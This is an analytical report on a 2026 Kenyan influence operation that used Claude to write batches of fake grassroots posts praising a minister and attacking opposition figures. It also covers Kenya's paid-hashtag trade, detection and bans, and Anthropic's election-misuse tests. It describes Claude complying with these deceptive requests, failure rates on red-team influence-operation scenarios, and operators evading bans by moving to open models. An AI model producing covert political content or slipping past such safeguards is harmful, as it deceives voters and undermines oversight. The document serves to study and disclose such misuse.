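Anthropic found the Kenyan activity on one platform, although the posts were formatted for several. If someone had also published them on Facebook, the operation would have been in Category Two, even if nobody there had read them. Anthropic does not say which other platforms it checked. It could not have checked private WhatsApp groups. Researchers find it hard to follow a message from one such group to the next, according to another chapter in the Carnegie Endowment collection.

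The number of communities is less certain. Anthropic wrote that the activity stayed within a network of "fake accounts and local influences". "Influences" is probably a misprint for "influencers", because the same case study mentions Kenyan agencies that pay local influencers. Fake accounts that only repost one another make up one community at most, but influencers have their own followers. If a comedian, a football fan and a political commentator had all posted the material, it could have reached three communities, and the operation would belong in Category Two. Category One is correct if the influencers shared one audience or had almost none, but Anthropic doesn't describe their audiences.

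Anthropic reports no sign that the posts reached Nimmo's higher categories, such as a newspaper quoting one as a real opinion or a well-known politician sharing one. Kenyan media repeated the operation's claims in September, but stories such as allAfrica's presented them as part of a deception, and Nimmo counts only uncritical coverage as a breakout.

The published evidence therefore supports a rating of One or Two, with One the better fit if the influencers were minor.

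### The claim that the posts reached nobody

Anthropic's definition of Category One refers to a single community, which can consist of real people. If the network included influencers, it had at least a few real people and probably some real followers too. Anyone searching X for one of the hashtags could also have seen a public post.

Anthropic may have meant that it saw no noticeable response from outside the network. It was more careful in other cases, writing that most of the French agency's articles had "little observable engagement" from real audiences and that it had "no evidence" of a wider audience for the Bangladeshi videos. Only in the Kenyan case, out of nine, did it say outright that the operation reached no real people. It would also have needed to know what the posts' readers thought to know that the posts had influenced nobody.

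Anthropic does not say how many views the "inauthentic commenting accounts" shown in its image of the Kenyan operation received, or how many accounts there were. It counted more than 250 commenting accounts in the French operation and about 1,000 fake accounts in the Malaysian one. The Kenyan accounts' reach also depends on where they commented, because a real politician's followers can see a comment under that politician's post even if the commenting account has no followers.

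Anthropic does not report matching any text Claude wrote for the Kenyan operator to a post on X. It did find such matches for Russian state media, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and a post on Sputnik Africa's X account. Without matches for the Kenyan operation, an outsider cannot tell how many of the posts the operator published.

These gaps do not suggest that the operation had a large audience. Anthropic found that most of the material in its nine cases drew little or no genuine engagement, and nothing it published about Kenya suggests that this operation was an exception. The posts may have done badly because people ignored them, or Anthropic may have removed the account before the operator had built up a following.

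### How the other operations rated

The table below compares Anthropic's ratings. It did not rate the four accounts that produced material for Russian state media.

| Operation | Category | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | Four | Daily FM radio broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets |
| Iran | Three | Several platforms, including channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards |
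| Bangladesh | Three | Matching videos on several channels and platforms |
| United Arab Emirates | Three | Activity on several social media platforms |
| French agency | Two | Its own websites and matching social media accounts |
| Malaysia | Two | Several platforms, with no evidence of breakout |
| MEK-aligned network | Two | Its own media outlets and amplifying accounts |
| Kenya | One | One platform, within the network |
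| Russian state media | None given | Not applicable |

Anthropic seems to have applied the scale loosely. Category Three requires several communities as well as several platforms, yet Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation there while reporting no evidence that its videos had an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. Nimmo put Secondary Infektion, which showed a similar pattern on far more platforms, in Category Two. The gap between the Bangladeshi operation's Category Three and the Kenyan operation's Category One therefore mainly reflects how many platforms each operator used, and is not good evidence that more people saw the Bangladeshi videos.

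Anthropic concluded that the widest genuine reach came from state media, because these outlets already had audiences. In the Central African Republic, Radio Lengo Songo, which the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded, broadcast the operator's material every day. Anthropic gives no listening figures, so its conclusion rests mostly on the kind of outlet involved. An individual item could still have a small audience, as the Telegram post with 2,000 views did.

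An operator without a radio station can sometimes reach a news outlet's audience if a reporter quotes its posts. The Los Angeles Times included two troll tweets in a story about a Twitter backlash to Starbucks's decision to hire refugees. A Kenyan reporter looking for public reaction to the tariff decision could likewise have mistaken one of this operator's posts for genuine opinion. One such story would have moved the operation from Category One to Category Four.

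### Getting a hashtag into the trending list

Fake posts can matter even if hardly anyone reads them, because each one adds to the number of posts using a hashtag and can help it trend. X lists the topics trending in a country, and people who follow none of the accounts involved can see that list. If enough accounts had used #PowerReliefKE at once, users might have seen the hashtag there and concluded that Kenyans were talking about cheaper electricity. Real supporters of the government might then have joined in.

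Fifty posts would not add much to that count. GetDayTrends' *Twitter Trends in Kenya* (2024), a page on an independent tracking site, lists the three most tweeted hashtags in Kenya over 24 hours, with between 10,500 and 13,700 tweets each. The operator would have needed 210 batches of 50 posts to match the third. Topics with fewer than 10,000 tweets also trended, so a hashtag could trend with fewer posts, especially if they came in a sudden burst. The operator would probably still have needed help from other accounts, which paid hashtag campaigns in Kenya provide.

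Anthropic does not say whether either of the operator's hashtags trended. If one did, the posts probably helped a message reach several communities, and a Category One rating would be too low.

### The data that would settle it

Researchers with a list of the accounts and Claude's original text could add up the views, replies and reposts that the operator's posts received from outside the network. View counts alone would not be enough, because people can fake them. In the Malaysian case, Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the prime minister's account.

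Researchers would also have to decide which accounts were real. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) warns that genuine communities may independently use similar language. Anthropic underestimated the reach if it counted sincere supporters as fake accounts, while researchers would overestimate it if they mistook well-disguised fake accounts for real readers.

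The hashtags would be easier to study. DFRLab's *How Kenya’s tax bill protests spread online* (2024) tracked the protest hashtags of 23 to 29 June 2024 on X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. DFRLab took the trending topics on X from a tracking site and measured engagement with a commercial monitoring tool. It found millions of views for #RejectFinanceBill2024. A similar study of #PowerReliefKE from June to August 2026 could show when and how often people used it, and whether it trended. Posts that X or the account holders have since deleted would be missing unless someone had saved them.

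### Whether more AI-written posts mean more influence

Claude's main contribution was to produce many differently worded posts quickly, so research on such posts is the best guide to what they could have achieved. Experiments in which people talk with a chatbot are less relevant because a chatbot can answer objections, which the Kenyan posts could not do.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025) examined a real operation before and after it adopted AI. DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet, mostly copied articles from other sites until September 2023, when its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found that daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the period before AI. They could not rule out that something else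 about the operation had changed at the same time.

A survey experiment also tested whether the articles had become less convincing. In it, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from a set of ten from before the change and ten from after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore seems to have increased output without making the articles less persuasive. But participants were given the articles, so the experiment didn't measure how many people would have found them on their own.

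DC Weekly reached a large audience with a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. According to Wack and colleagues, tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. They describe such stories as carefully crafted and suggest that most of the site's articles served mainly to make it look like a real news outlet. That may have helped the yacht story seem credible.

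*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025), also in PNAS Nexus, describes an experiment closer to the Kenyan method. The researchers took messages that many accounts had copied word for word in two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about Covid-19, and had ChatGPT reword them. They showed 1,200 people sets of ten posts. In one group, seven of the ten posts repeated a campaign's message in identical words. In another, seven repeated it in ChatGPT's different wordings. A control group saw unrelated posts.

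Repeating the campaigns' claims, in either identical or reworded posts, did not significantly increase belief in them across all participants. The reworded posts raised people's estimate of how much of the public agreed with the campaign's broad claim by 1.7 points compared with the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2). The identical posts raised it by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two was not significant either, so the experiment does not show that rewording works better than copying. Compared with the control group, people who saw identical posts became less willing to share them, but people who saw reworded posts did not.

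These results fit the apparent purpose of the Kenyan posts, which might have made Wandayi look more popular without persuading anyone that he deserved the credit. The effect in Kenya could have been larger than in the experiment, because people there could have seen the posts repeatedly over weeks, and Dash and colleagues found a bigger rise in perceived agreement among participants who knew less about the topic. It could also have been much smaller, because few people on X would see a feed in which seven out of ten posts made the same point, and some people may never have seen the posts at all.

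Research on X suggests that a few accounts spread most AI-written political text. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, studied posts about the 2024 US presidential election and classified about 1.4 per cent of the texts as AI-generated. Roughly 3 per cent of the accounts that spread such texts were responsible for 80 per cent of them. The true figures may differ, because Dash and colleagues found that standard detectors did little better than chance at telling their reworded posts from the originals.

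An older Russian operation shows how much reach depends on distribution. During the 2016 US election, about 400 people at the Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. They used 470 pages, accounts and groups, and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, though researchers still disagree about the effect. The Kenyan operator could have matched that weekly output with 20 batches from Claude, but would still have needed accounts that people followed.

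## Who may have been behind it

Anthropic did not name a person, firm or party as responsible for the Kenyan posts. It based some of its statements about their origin on what it saw in a Claude account and inferred others from hashtags.

Anthropic's firmest claim about who was responsible is that "a single actor" used the account. It did not explain how it ruled out several people sharing one login, and the same case study refers to "the people behind" the operation. One person could have typed every prompt while others chose the messages and published the posts.

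Anthropic was more cautious about where the operation came from. It wrote that the activity "appears consistent with an entirely domestic Kenyan operation", but did not explain why. The subject matter supports this, since few foreign governments would have an interest in who gets credit for a Kenyan electricity tariff. But *Influence for Hire in Africa* (Cornelissen, Findlay and Scholtz, 2026) points out that foreign clients can hire local networks without working in the country, so an operator in Kenya could have had a client elsewhere.

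Anthropic "found no evidence of government involvement", but such involvement might not have appeared in its records. In the Iranian operations, users told Claude where they worked, and in the Emirati one, an instruction file named the officials who were to receive the work. A Kenyan operator who got talking points over WhatsApp and pasted them into Claude without mentioning a client would have left no such trace. The finding also does not cover political parties, which are not part of the government. An official sponsor remains possible, but there is no published evidence that Wandayi, his ministry or his party ordered the posts, despite what some Kenyan headlines implied.

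Anthropic's weakest claim is that the operation was "plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition", because the posts' tone and hashtags show whom they helped, not who ordered them. Anthropic made this distinction more clearly in the Bangladeshi case, where it wrote that the fake news served the Awami League but that Anthropic had no proof the party had directed or funded it. Anthropic also gave a confidence level for some other attributions, such as "high" for the link to Emirati officials, but not for the Kenyan one.

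By November, nobody appeared to have learned more about who was behind the operation. YAC News' *Russian networks and Israeli contractors spread disinformation across Africa* (2026) still described only "a single Kenyan operator", and noted that it is harder to find out who commissions such work than who does it.

### The "pro-government operator" and the missing organisation

Two of Anthropic's phrases seem to claim more than the rest of its account supports.

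Introducing the nine influence operations it reports, Anthropic calls the Kenyan user "a pro-government operator". This can be consistent with its finding of no government involvement, because a person can support a government without having any contact with it. But the phrase describes the user's loyalties, and Anthropic had evidence only about the posts, which someone who didn't support the government could have produced for a fee.

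Anthropic's statement that it had removed "the account and the organization behind it" is hard to explain, because a few paragraphs earlier it wrote that it had "not identified the exact organization responsible".

Anthropic may have reused a stock sentence, since a nearly identical one appears in the Central African case and a similar one in the case of the French advertising agency. It also uses the word "organization" for a business or developer account, which may have only one user, so it may have meant that it closed a customer account. Or it may have removed a small marketing business it knew of, and the organisation it could not identify was that business's client. Anthropic has not explained the wording, so the sentence is not good evidence that it knew of a firm.

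A remark elsewhere in Anthropic's report makes it somewhat more likely that a firm was behind the posts. Anthropic wrote that in two of the nine cases "a working advertising or marketing firm" ran the operation alongside ordinary commercial work. The French agency is clearly one of them. The other could be the Istanbul company in the Malaysian case, but Anthropic calls that a technology company and mentions no ordinary commercial work by it, while it does describe such work in the Kenyan case. If Anthropic was counting Kenya, it believed that a marketing firm was behind the posts, though it never states this in its case study.

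### Kenya's market for hired posts

The Kenyan agencies that Anthropic mentioned pay local influencers and are part of the influence-for-hire trade, which researchers have documented in some detail.

Some of the sellers have been foreign. In *Kenya. « Cambridge Analytica m'a payé pour salir Odinga »* (Amalemba, 2026), a go-between says that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy involved in Kenya's 2013 and 2017 elections, paid him to smear Raila Odinga. OCCRP reported in *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* that Team Jorge, a covert group that charges millions of dollars for hacking and disinformation, appeared to have meddled in the 2022 election.

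Local campaigns on X cost far less. In 2021 two Mozilla Foundation fellows, Odanga Madung and Brian Obilo, spent two months studying campaigns on what was then Twitter and interviewed influencers who had taken part. Many supported a constitutional amendment backed by Kenyatta's government, and attacked the judges and activists who stood in its way. VICE reported that the researchers found 3,742 accounts and at least 31 artificial hashtags.

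Influencers told the Mozilla Foundation's researchers that organisers paid them roughly $10 to $15 a day, through the mobile-money service M-Pesa, for taking part in three campaigns. The foundation found that some had a retainer of about $250 a month. The campaigns' main aim was to get a hashtag into Twitter's trending list, and eight of the 11 succeeded. One influencer said that owners of verified accounts rented them out for a share of the money, but the owners the researchers contacted denied it. Twitter later acted against more than 100 accounts.

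The trade continued. The Mozilla Foundation fellows' second study covered the reaction in Kenya to the Pandora Papers, a leak of records about offshore wealth. They examined more than 10,000 tweets and 2,000 accounts that behaved inauthentically. Influencers again described regular pay from hidden employers.

The most detailed recent account comes from Amnesty International's *This fear, everyone is feeling it* (2025), a report on online attacks against young Kenyan activists. Amnesty interviewed a man it calls John about his paid political and commercial campaigns. His clients included government figures. He belonged to a WhatsApp network of about 20 people and knew of five such networks. A government contact gave the members key messages, which they turned into posts with catchy hashtags and images, often using AI tools.

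John said the network started at 6 am and could publish up to 3,000 posts in a morning. Each member typically ran a dozen or more accounts, with spares in case X suspended some. An account needed at least 10,000 followers to qualify, and gaining that many could take a year. He said getting a topic into Kenya's top five trends cost 25,000 to 50,000 shillings a day in total, or about $190 to $390. Split equally among 20 people, that is about $10 to $20 each, close to what Mozilla's sources had earned four years earlier.

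The prices come from one anonymous insider, John, but other evidence supports his account of the scale. The Kenyan data journalist Linda Ngari found that about 200 accounts posted more than 3,000 tweets on the morning of 8 July 2024, in a campaign that smeared anti-tax protesters as a front for gay-rights groups. John said he had no part in that campaign, but the team he described, 20 people with a dozen accounts each, would have had a similar number, about 240. However, Ngari's figures had been public for eight months when he spoke to Amnesty International, so he could have known them.

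The Kenyan government did not directly answer the claim about paid posts. In a reply that Amnesty International published, Interior Cabinet Secretary Kipchumba Murkomen said that the government "does not sanction harassment, or violence against any citizen", which leaves open whether officials pay for flattering posts. Activists believe that they do. One student leader told Amnesty about the "527 bloggers", a nickname for people he said the government paid to abuse its critics.

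Some government spending on influencers is public. *Govt to Pay Influencers Up to Sh100,000 to Shape Online Narrative* (Nairobi Wire, January 2026) reported that the information ministry planned to spend up to 100 million shillings a year on influencers and bloggers to improve the government's image. At John's prices, that would pay for between five and 11 networks like his every day of the year. However, a published budget for promotion is not evidence of covert posting, which would depend on whether the influencers disclosed who was paying them.

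Cornelissen and colleagues describe how an order typically moves through the African market. A client writes a brief with objectives, deadlines and deliverables. Brokers offer it to influencers with large followings, who then use WhatsApp or Telegram to organise smaller accounts to like, repost or comment at set times. Participants send screenshots as proof and receive mobile money or phone data. The client can deny involvement because several people stand between them and the posts. Cornelissen and colleagues stress that most participants are real people using their own accounts, whereas John described people who each ran many accounts. Anthropic's description of the Kenyan network has elements of both, since it includes fake accounts and apparent influencers.

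Pro-government accounts had already attacked the targets of the 2026 posts in 2024. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) examined a network that promoted pro-government hashtags during the tax protests. The network accused Kenyatta and Gachagua, who was then still Ruto's deputy, of hijacking the protests. Many of its accounts had also joined other political campaigns, so DFRLab discussed them as disinformation for hire. In 2021 hired influencers had promoted a constitutional change that Kenyatta's government wanted, and by 2024 similar accounts were attacking Kenyatta. This shift is easier to explain by who was paying than by a change in political views.

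Claims that the opposition is divided also appear in another dispute. Omelo reported in *How government-backed bloggers are creating tension in Linda Mwananchi* that sources in Edwin Sifuna's movement accused an online campaign of portraying the movement's leaders as split. The sources have an interest in making this accusation, and nothing published links that campaign to the Claude account.

### An earlier case with a Kenyan client

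Anthropic had already found someone using Claude for political work on Kenya. Its April 2025 report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*, described a commercial "influence-as-a-service" operation that ran more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries.

Claude wrote the personas' replies and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the posts it came across from other users. The operator kept a structured record of each persona's history and political views to keep its behaviour consistent. If someone accused a persona of being a bot, it was supposed to answer with humour or sarcasm. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

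The Hacker News (2025) reported at least four campaigns and said the personas promoted political figures and development projects in Kenya. Other campaigns praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business or supported Albanian politicians. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm that a state was behind them. It did not name the operator, the clients or the Kenyan politicians.

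No published evidence connects this service to GTG-54004. Both involved favourable posts about Kenyan politicians, and both operators did commercial work, but their methods were very different. The 2025 operator built software to run long-lived personas on two platforms, while the 2026 operator seems to have copied batches of text by hand. Anthropic held the records of both cases and mentioned the earlier service in the introduction to its 2026 influence cases, but did not link them. This is only slight evidence against a connection, because Anthropic did not say that it had looked for one.

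### Four explanations for the operator

The best clue to the operator's occupation is their retail work under the marketing name "SHANKI"/"Elkins Marketer". The name does not identify anyone, because people can trade under any name, and a person or business with a similar name may have nothing to do with the operation.

Anthropic does not say whether the retail or the political work came first, or whether the shops or anyone else paid for either. The table lists four explanations and what to expect if each were true.

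| Explanation | What one would expect to find | Fit with the published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A paid contractor | Unrelated clients, one reusable method, talking points from someone else | Good, but Anthropic reports no fee, brief or client |
| A party's communications team | Mostly political work, close attention to the party line, perhaps internal documents | The messages fit; the retail work does not |
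| A volunteer supporter | Strong personal views, few accounts, no paying customers | The simple method fits; the retail work and fake accounts fit less well |
| A marketer seeking clients | Sample campaigns, a brand name, results to show to politicians | The marketing name fits; Anthropic reports no sales pitch |

The idea that the operator was a contractor explains the most with the fewest extra assumptions. The operator had Claude turn somebody's messages into many posts that looked like the views of ordinary people, and John's network did roughly the same for its government contact. A batch of 50 posts would also be a natural unit to sell. At John's prices, though, a batch would have earned only about 400 to 800 shillings ($3 to $6), and those prices included publishing the posts from established accounts. If "several sessions" meant only a handful of batches, the political posts were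 probably a small job or one part of a larger one.

The contractor explanation also fits easily because a contractor might write almost anything for almost anyone. Few discoveries about the posts would count against it.

A party team is less likely than a contractor to have written advertisements for shops, but a party could have hired the contractor. Evidence for a contractor is therefore not evidence against a party's involvement. If the operator knew about the tariff withdrawal before Wandayi announced it, that would suggest a party was involved, but nobody can check this without the dates of the sessions.

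The retail work does not rule out a volunteer either. Cornelissen and colleagues found that many skilled practitioners in Kenya and elsewhere learned their methods in protest and reform movements, and that many still volunteer for causes they believe in while selling their services to others. A marketer who admired Wandayi could have spent evenings reusing a template from work. The fake accounts make this less likely, because few volunteers would spend a year building them up. But Anthropic does not say that the operator controlled the accounts that amplified praise for Wandayi. It is also unclear whether the operator was the returning user whose activity on OpenAI's platform prompted Anthropic's investigation. If so, that persistence would be more typical of someone with customers than of a casual supporter.

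A marketer looking for clients might have written the political posts as unpaid samples for a politician or an agency. The tariff decision would have been a good subject because it was popular and a particular minister could take credit for it. Attacks on Gachagua and Kenyatta would make less sense if the marketer hoped to sell to every party, but they could suit someone seeking work from the governing side. Claude could have produced identical text for a paid contractor, so the posts alone may not show whether anyone ordered them.

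Proof that the operator was a contractor would not identify the client. In the French case, Anthropic named the agency but could not confirm which customers had commissioned the articles.

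## How the account was found and removed

After a tip from OpenAI, Anthropic investigated suspected coordinated inauthentic behaviour in Kenya and found the operation's account. Anthropic says the tip concerned "recidivist activity", or repeat offending, on OpenAI's own platform. Anthropic removed the account and built detection based on the operation's recurring pattern of use, which could reveal the same actor under a new account.

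Anthropic gives no date for any of these steps. The operator probably produced the tariff posts between early June and the end of August 2026, so Anthropic probably removed the account in the same period. The Capital FM story on allAfrica gives no dates either. It says Anthropic banned "the accounts involved", but Anthropic wrote of only one account.

### The tip

OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) uses the word "recidivist" for a Russian operation that tried to use the company's models again after being exposed by OpenAI in October 2024. If the tip used the word in the same sense, OpenAI had already acted against someone and then found them back on its platform. Anthropic does not say that this person was the Claude operator. That is the most likely reading, since the tip led to the account, but a tip about one Kenyan network could also have led to a different one.

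Neither company appears to have said what information OpenAI passed on. It could have been just an email address. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. That match helped connect the account to hackers whom security firms were already tracking.

Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations through its own detection systems or investigations. Of the other two, the investigation of the Kenyan operation began with information from another AI company, and that of the Russian operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner.

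### No matching case from OpenAI

OpenAI does not appear to have published a case that matches the Kenyan one. In June 2025 OpenAI (2025) reported ten cases, four of them probably Chinese and others with apparent links to Cambodia, the Philippines, Russia or Iran. A year later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered two Chinese operations, and in August OpenAI described a Russian one. According to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), an OpenAI report in October 2026, a month after Anthropic's, covered Russian and Iranian cases.

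Some older cases partly resemble the Kenyan one. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) describes the case closest in method. People in Rwanda used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments, usually with hashtags, and a range of accounts posted them on X before the country's election. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) linked comments and articles supporting a candidate in Ghana's presidential election to a company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates.

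In February 2026, OpenAI reported on an operation it named "No Bell", in which a user, probably in Russia, wrote articles and posts about African geopolitics. Some appeared on Facebook pages posing as news outlets in Kenya and other countries. The user mostly praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and Western governments, and sometimes pasted in Russian-language instructions from a manager. This makes the user a poor match for someone writing about a Kenyan electricity tariff.

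OpenAI may have banned the Kenyan user without writing about it. It has publicly connected one of its cases to one of Anthropic's before. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) exposed a group of accounts that wrote comments for X and Facebook, many of them praising Azerbaijan. A year later, OpenAI reported that the same actor was behind the influence-as-a-service business that Anthropic had exposed in 2025, which had used fake personas to promote politicians in Kenya.

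An actor whom OpenAI had already banned had therefore used Claude for Kenyan politics at least once. Neither company has suggested that this actor was connected to the 2026 tip, and GTG-54004 looked to Anthropic like a purely Kenyan operation. OpenAI said Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" let it make the A2Z connection. The short Kenyan case study contains much less information that other investigators could use.

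### What an AI company and a social network can each see

Anthropic has the operator's prompts, Claude's drafts and details of the account that requested them. X has the accounts that published the posts, records of when those accounts were created and used, and the posts' view and reply counts.

Prompts can reveal who is giving the orders, which a finished post rarely does. Huo reported that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which revealed more about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Prompts can also connect material that looks unrelated online. In Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), OpenAI said it could not have connected a set of tweets to certain web articles without seeing how the people behind them used AI.

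A social network's records show other things, such as who runs a page and how many people see its posts. Facebook's information on the "No Bell" pages showed that some had administrators in Russia and Ukraine, and that a page called "Kenya Watchtower" had started out as "Farmtown5", which suggested to OpenAI that the operation had acquired it from an unrelated supplier. OpenAI also found that some posts for the Russian network Rybar drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. An investigator could not have predicted from the text alone which posts would do well.

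AI companies therefore depend on leads from social networks, which can in turn use theirs. Meta, which owns Facebook, gave OpenAI the leads for "No Bell" and for a Chinese operation that posted on both sides of American political disputes, described in OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025). In the Kenyan case, X could have used Claude's text to find the accounts that published it. Anthropic could have used X's login records to judge whether one person ran them all.

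### What happened on X

Anthropic reports no action by X against the Kenyan accounts, and X does not appear to have announced any. Anthropic does not specifically say that it told X about them. Its Bangladesh case study mentions sharing indicators with the platforms involved, "as in the other operations described here". This suggests that it did so for Kenya too, but the phrase may be a loose generalisation.

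X could also have suspended the accounts without telling anyone. When OpenAI examined a Chinese operation for its June 2026 report, it found that X appeared to have already suspended some of that operation's accounts independently.

Anthropic published no account names or other indicators for the Kenyan operation, though it listed web domains, server addresses, code repositories and fake accounts for the Malaysian one. Anthropic gave no reason, but it may have been reluctant to name accounts that could belong to real influencers. Without the names, Kenyans on X cannot easily check whether they follow one of the accounts.

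### Detection by behaviour

Anthropic also built detection around the operator's behaviour, because banning one account does not stop the operator from opening another. Anthropic does not say which behaviour it looks for. The case study mentions habits that might help identify the operator, such as reusing a template word for word for shops, but an honest marketing firm could have similar habits.

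A request to translate a text or build a website may be innocent or part of an abusive campaign. OpenAI calls this the "gray zone" and looks at patterns of behaviour over time instead of judging each request alone. A pattern will catch ordinary customers if it is too broad and miss the returning actor if it is too narrow. Anthropic has published no figures on either kind of error for the Kenyan signature, and has not said whether the new detection has caught anyone.

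### The rules the operator broke

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (24 April 2026) summarises the company's election rules. Customers may not use Claude for deceptive campaigning or for creating fake digital content meant to sway political debate. The rules also forbid voter fraud, tampering with voting systems and misleading people about how to vote.

The Kenyan operator broke the first two of these rules and Anthropic's separate ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The election rules do not cover the advertisements for shops, and Anthropic does not say whether it would have banned the operator for those alone.

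Anthropic allows open campaigning, and its tests treat a request for campaign content as legitimate. By contrast, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and makes no exception for messages that a campaign openly signs. A party press office requesting 50 signed posts might therefore break OpenAI's rules while complying with Anthropic's. OpenAI also prohibits deception about the origin of AI-generated content, so the Kenyan posts would have broken its rules too.

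### What the election tests measured

Anthropic's April page also reports results from testing its models for election-related misuse. One test used 600 prompts, half of them harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half legitimate, such as requests for material to encourage civic participation. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8 per cent).

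In another test, closer to what happened in Kenya, Anthropic simulated conversations in which a user works step by step through the tactics of an influence operation, such as fake personas, fabricated content and deceptive amplification. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 per cent of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90 per cent of the time. Anthropic does not give the number of conversations or define an appropriate response, so a failure could mean anything from one useful sentence to a finished campaign.

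Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation without a person prompting each step. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks. These tests have little bearing on the Kenyan case, where a person supplied the messages and seems to have copied out Claude's output by hand.

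The operator was probably still getting posts from Claude in June, weeks after Anthropic published these scores. The scores can still be accurate, because a score of 94 per cent describes Claude's behaviour in conversations that Anthropic designed, not the share of real operations that Claude stops.

The Kenyan operator's repeated success is hard to explain as a run of rare mistakes. If Claude had an independent 6 per cent chance of failing in each session, the chance of it failing in all three of three given sessions would be about 1 in 4,600. Claude probably tended to accept this kind of request, unless it also refused the operator many times and Anthropic does not mention those refusals. The operator may also have used a model that would have scored lower. Anthropic has not named the model, and its April page has no score for any Haiku model.

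The tests also don't measure how often Anthropic notices when Claude fails to refuse. Anthropic calls its automated classifiers, which flag possible violations, and its threat intelligence team an "always-on first line of defense", but it traces the Kenyan investigation to OpenAI's tip. Its own systems may have missed the account, or flagged it without anyone following up. Anthropic found seven influence operations without an outside tip, so its methods sometimes work, but calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many operations it never found.

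### The limits of a ban

If the returning user in OpenAI's tip was the Kenyan operator, a ban by one AI company had already failed to stop them. The Bangladeshi operator was just as persistent, going through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expects them to try to open more, but makes no such prediction about the Kenyan operator.

A banned user can also download an open model and run it on their own computer. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some actors had switched to open models after Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement created too much friction. The article, which was about state surveillance, reported that Mali's government ended up running its surveillance platform locally with other models.

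Short political posts are much easier to produce than a surveillance platform, so the Kenyan operator would lose little by switching. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would then have any prompts to examine, and a tip like the one that exposed this operation would be less likely.

Refusing a request also may not stop an operation. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

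Anthropic's ban took away a fast way of writing posts, though one person could still write a batch of 50 by hand in about half a working day. The ban did not remove the accounts on X or the talking points that the operator had before using Claude. Anthropic has not said whether the operator has tried to come back.

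## How Kenya responded

Kenyan news outlets reported the operation on 11 September 2026, the day after Anthropic disclosed it. One of them blamed Wandayi in a headline that the article did not support. On 22 September the Kenyan government signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic, after talks that had begun by July. Kenya has laws against publishing false information online, but they do not apply well to posts that deceived readers mainly about who was behind them.

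### Headlines and evidence

The least accurate headline was *How Opiyo Wandayi Turned Claude AI Into a Political Megaphone* (Bwire, 2026), on the technology news site TechMoran. Several paragraphs into the article, Bwire wrote that the campaign did not establish that Wandayi had used Claude or commissioned the posts.

TechMoran included the word "reportedly" in the headline on its page but left it out of the version that social networks and messaging apps use for link previews. In the accompanying summary, it stated as fact that Wandayi "used AI for a political amplification campaign". Someone who saw the link in a WhatsApp group would probably have seen the accusation without "reportedly".

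Bwire also made the opposite mistake when he wrote that Anthropic had found no evidence linking the government "or Wandayi directly" to the operation. Anthropic's finding concerned only government involvement and did not mention Wandayi. The article left out the posts about Gachagua, Kenyatta and the United Opposition, so its readers would have thought the whole operation was publicity for one minister.

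Capital FM gave a fuller account and quoted Anthropic at length, but made several smaller mistakes. It attributed the Breakout Scale to Anthropic, although Ben Nimmo devised it. It said the operator could copy and publish many posts at once, but Anthropic described only a tool for copying them. It also presented the case as an example of AI producing "personalised messages", though Anthropic did not report that the operator tailored the Kenyan posts to individual readers.

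Techweez put "Pro-Government Propaganda" in its headline, which describes the posts without blaming anyone for them. It was also more careful than Anthropic about electricity prices, calling the increase "planned" instead of "scheduled". Techweez linked both hashtags to X, but its link for #PowerReliefKE led to #PoweringTheNewKenya.

The headline of Kagonye's article in The Standard, *How Claude AI was misused to amplify praise for CS Wandayi*, also did not identify who had ordered the praise. According to the article's summary, the operator used Claude to "generate and post" the content, though Anthropic did not report that Claude posted anything.

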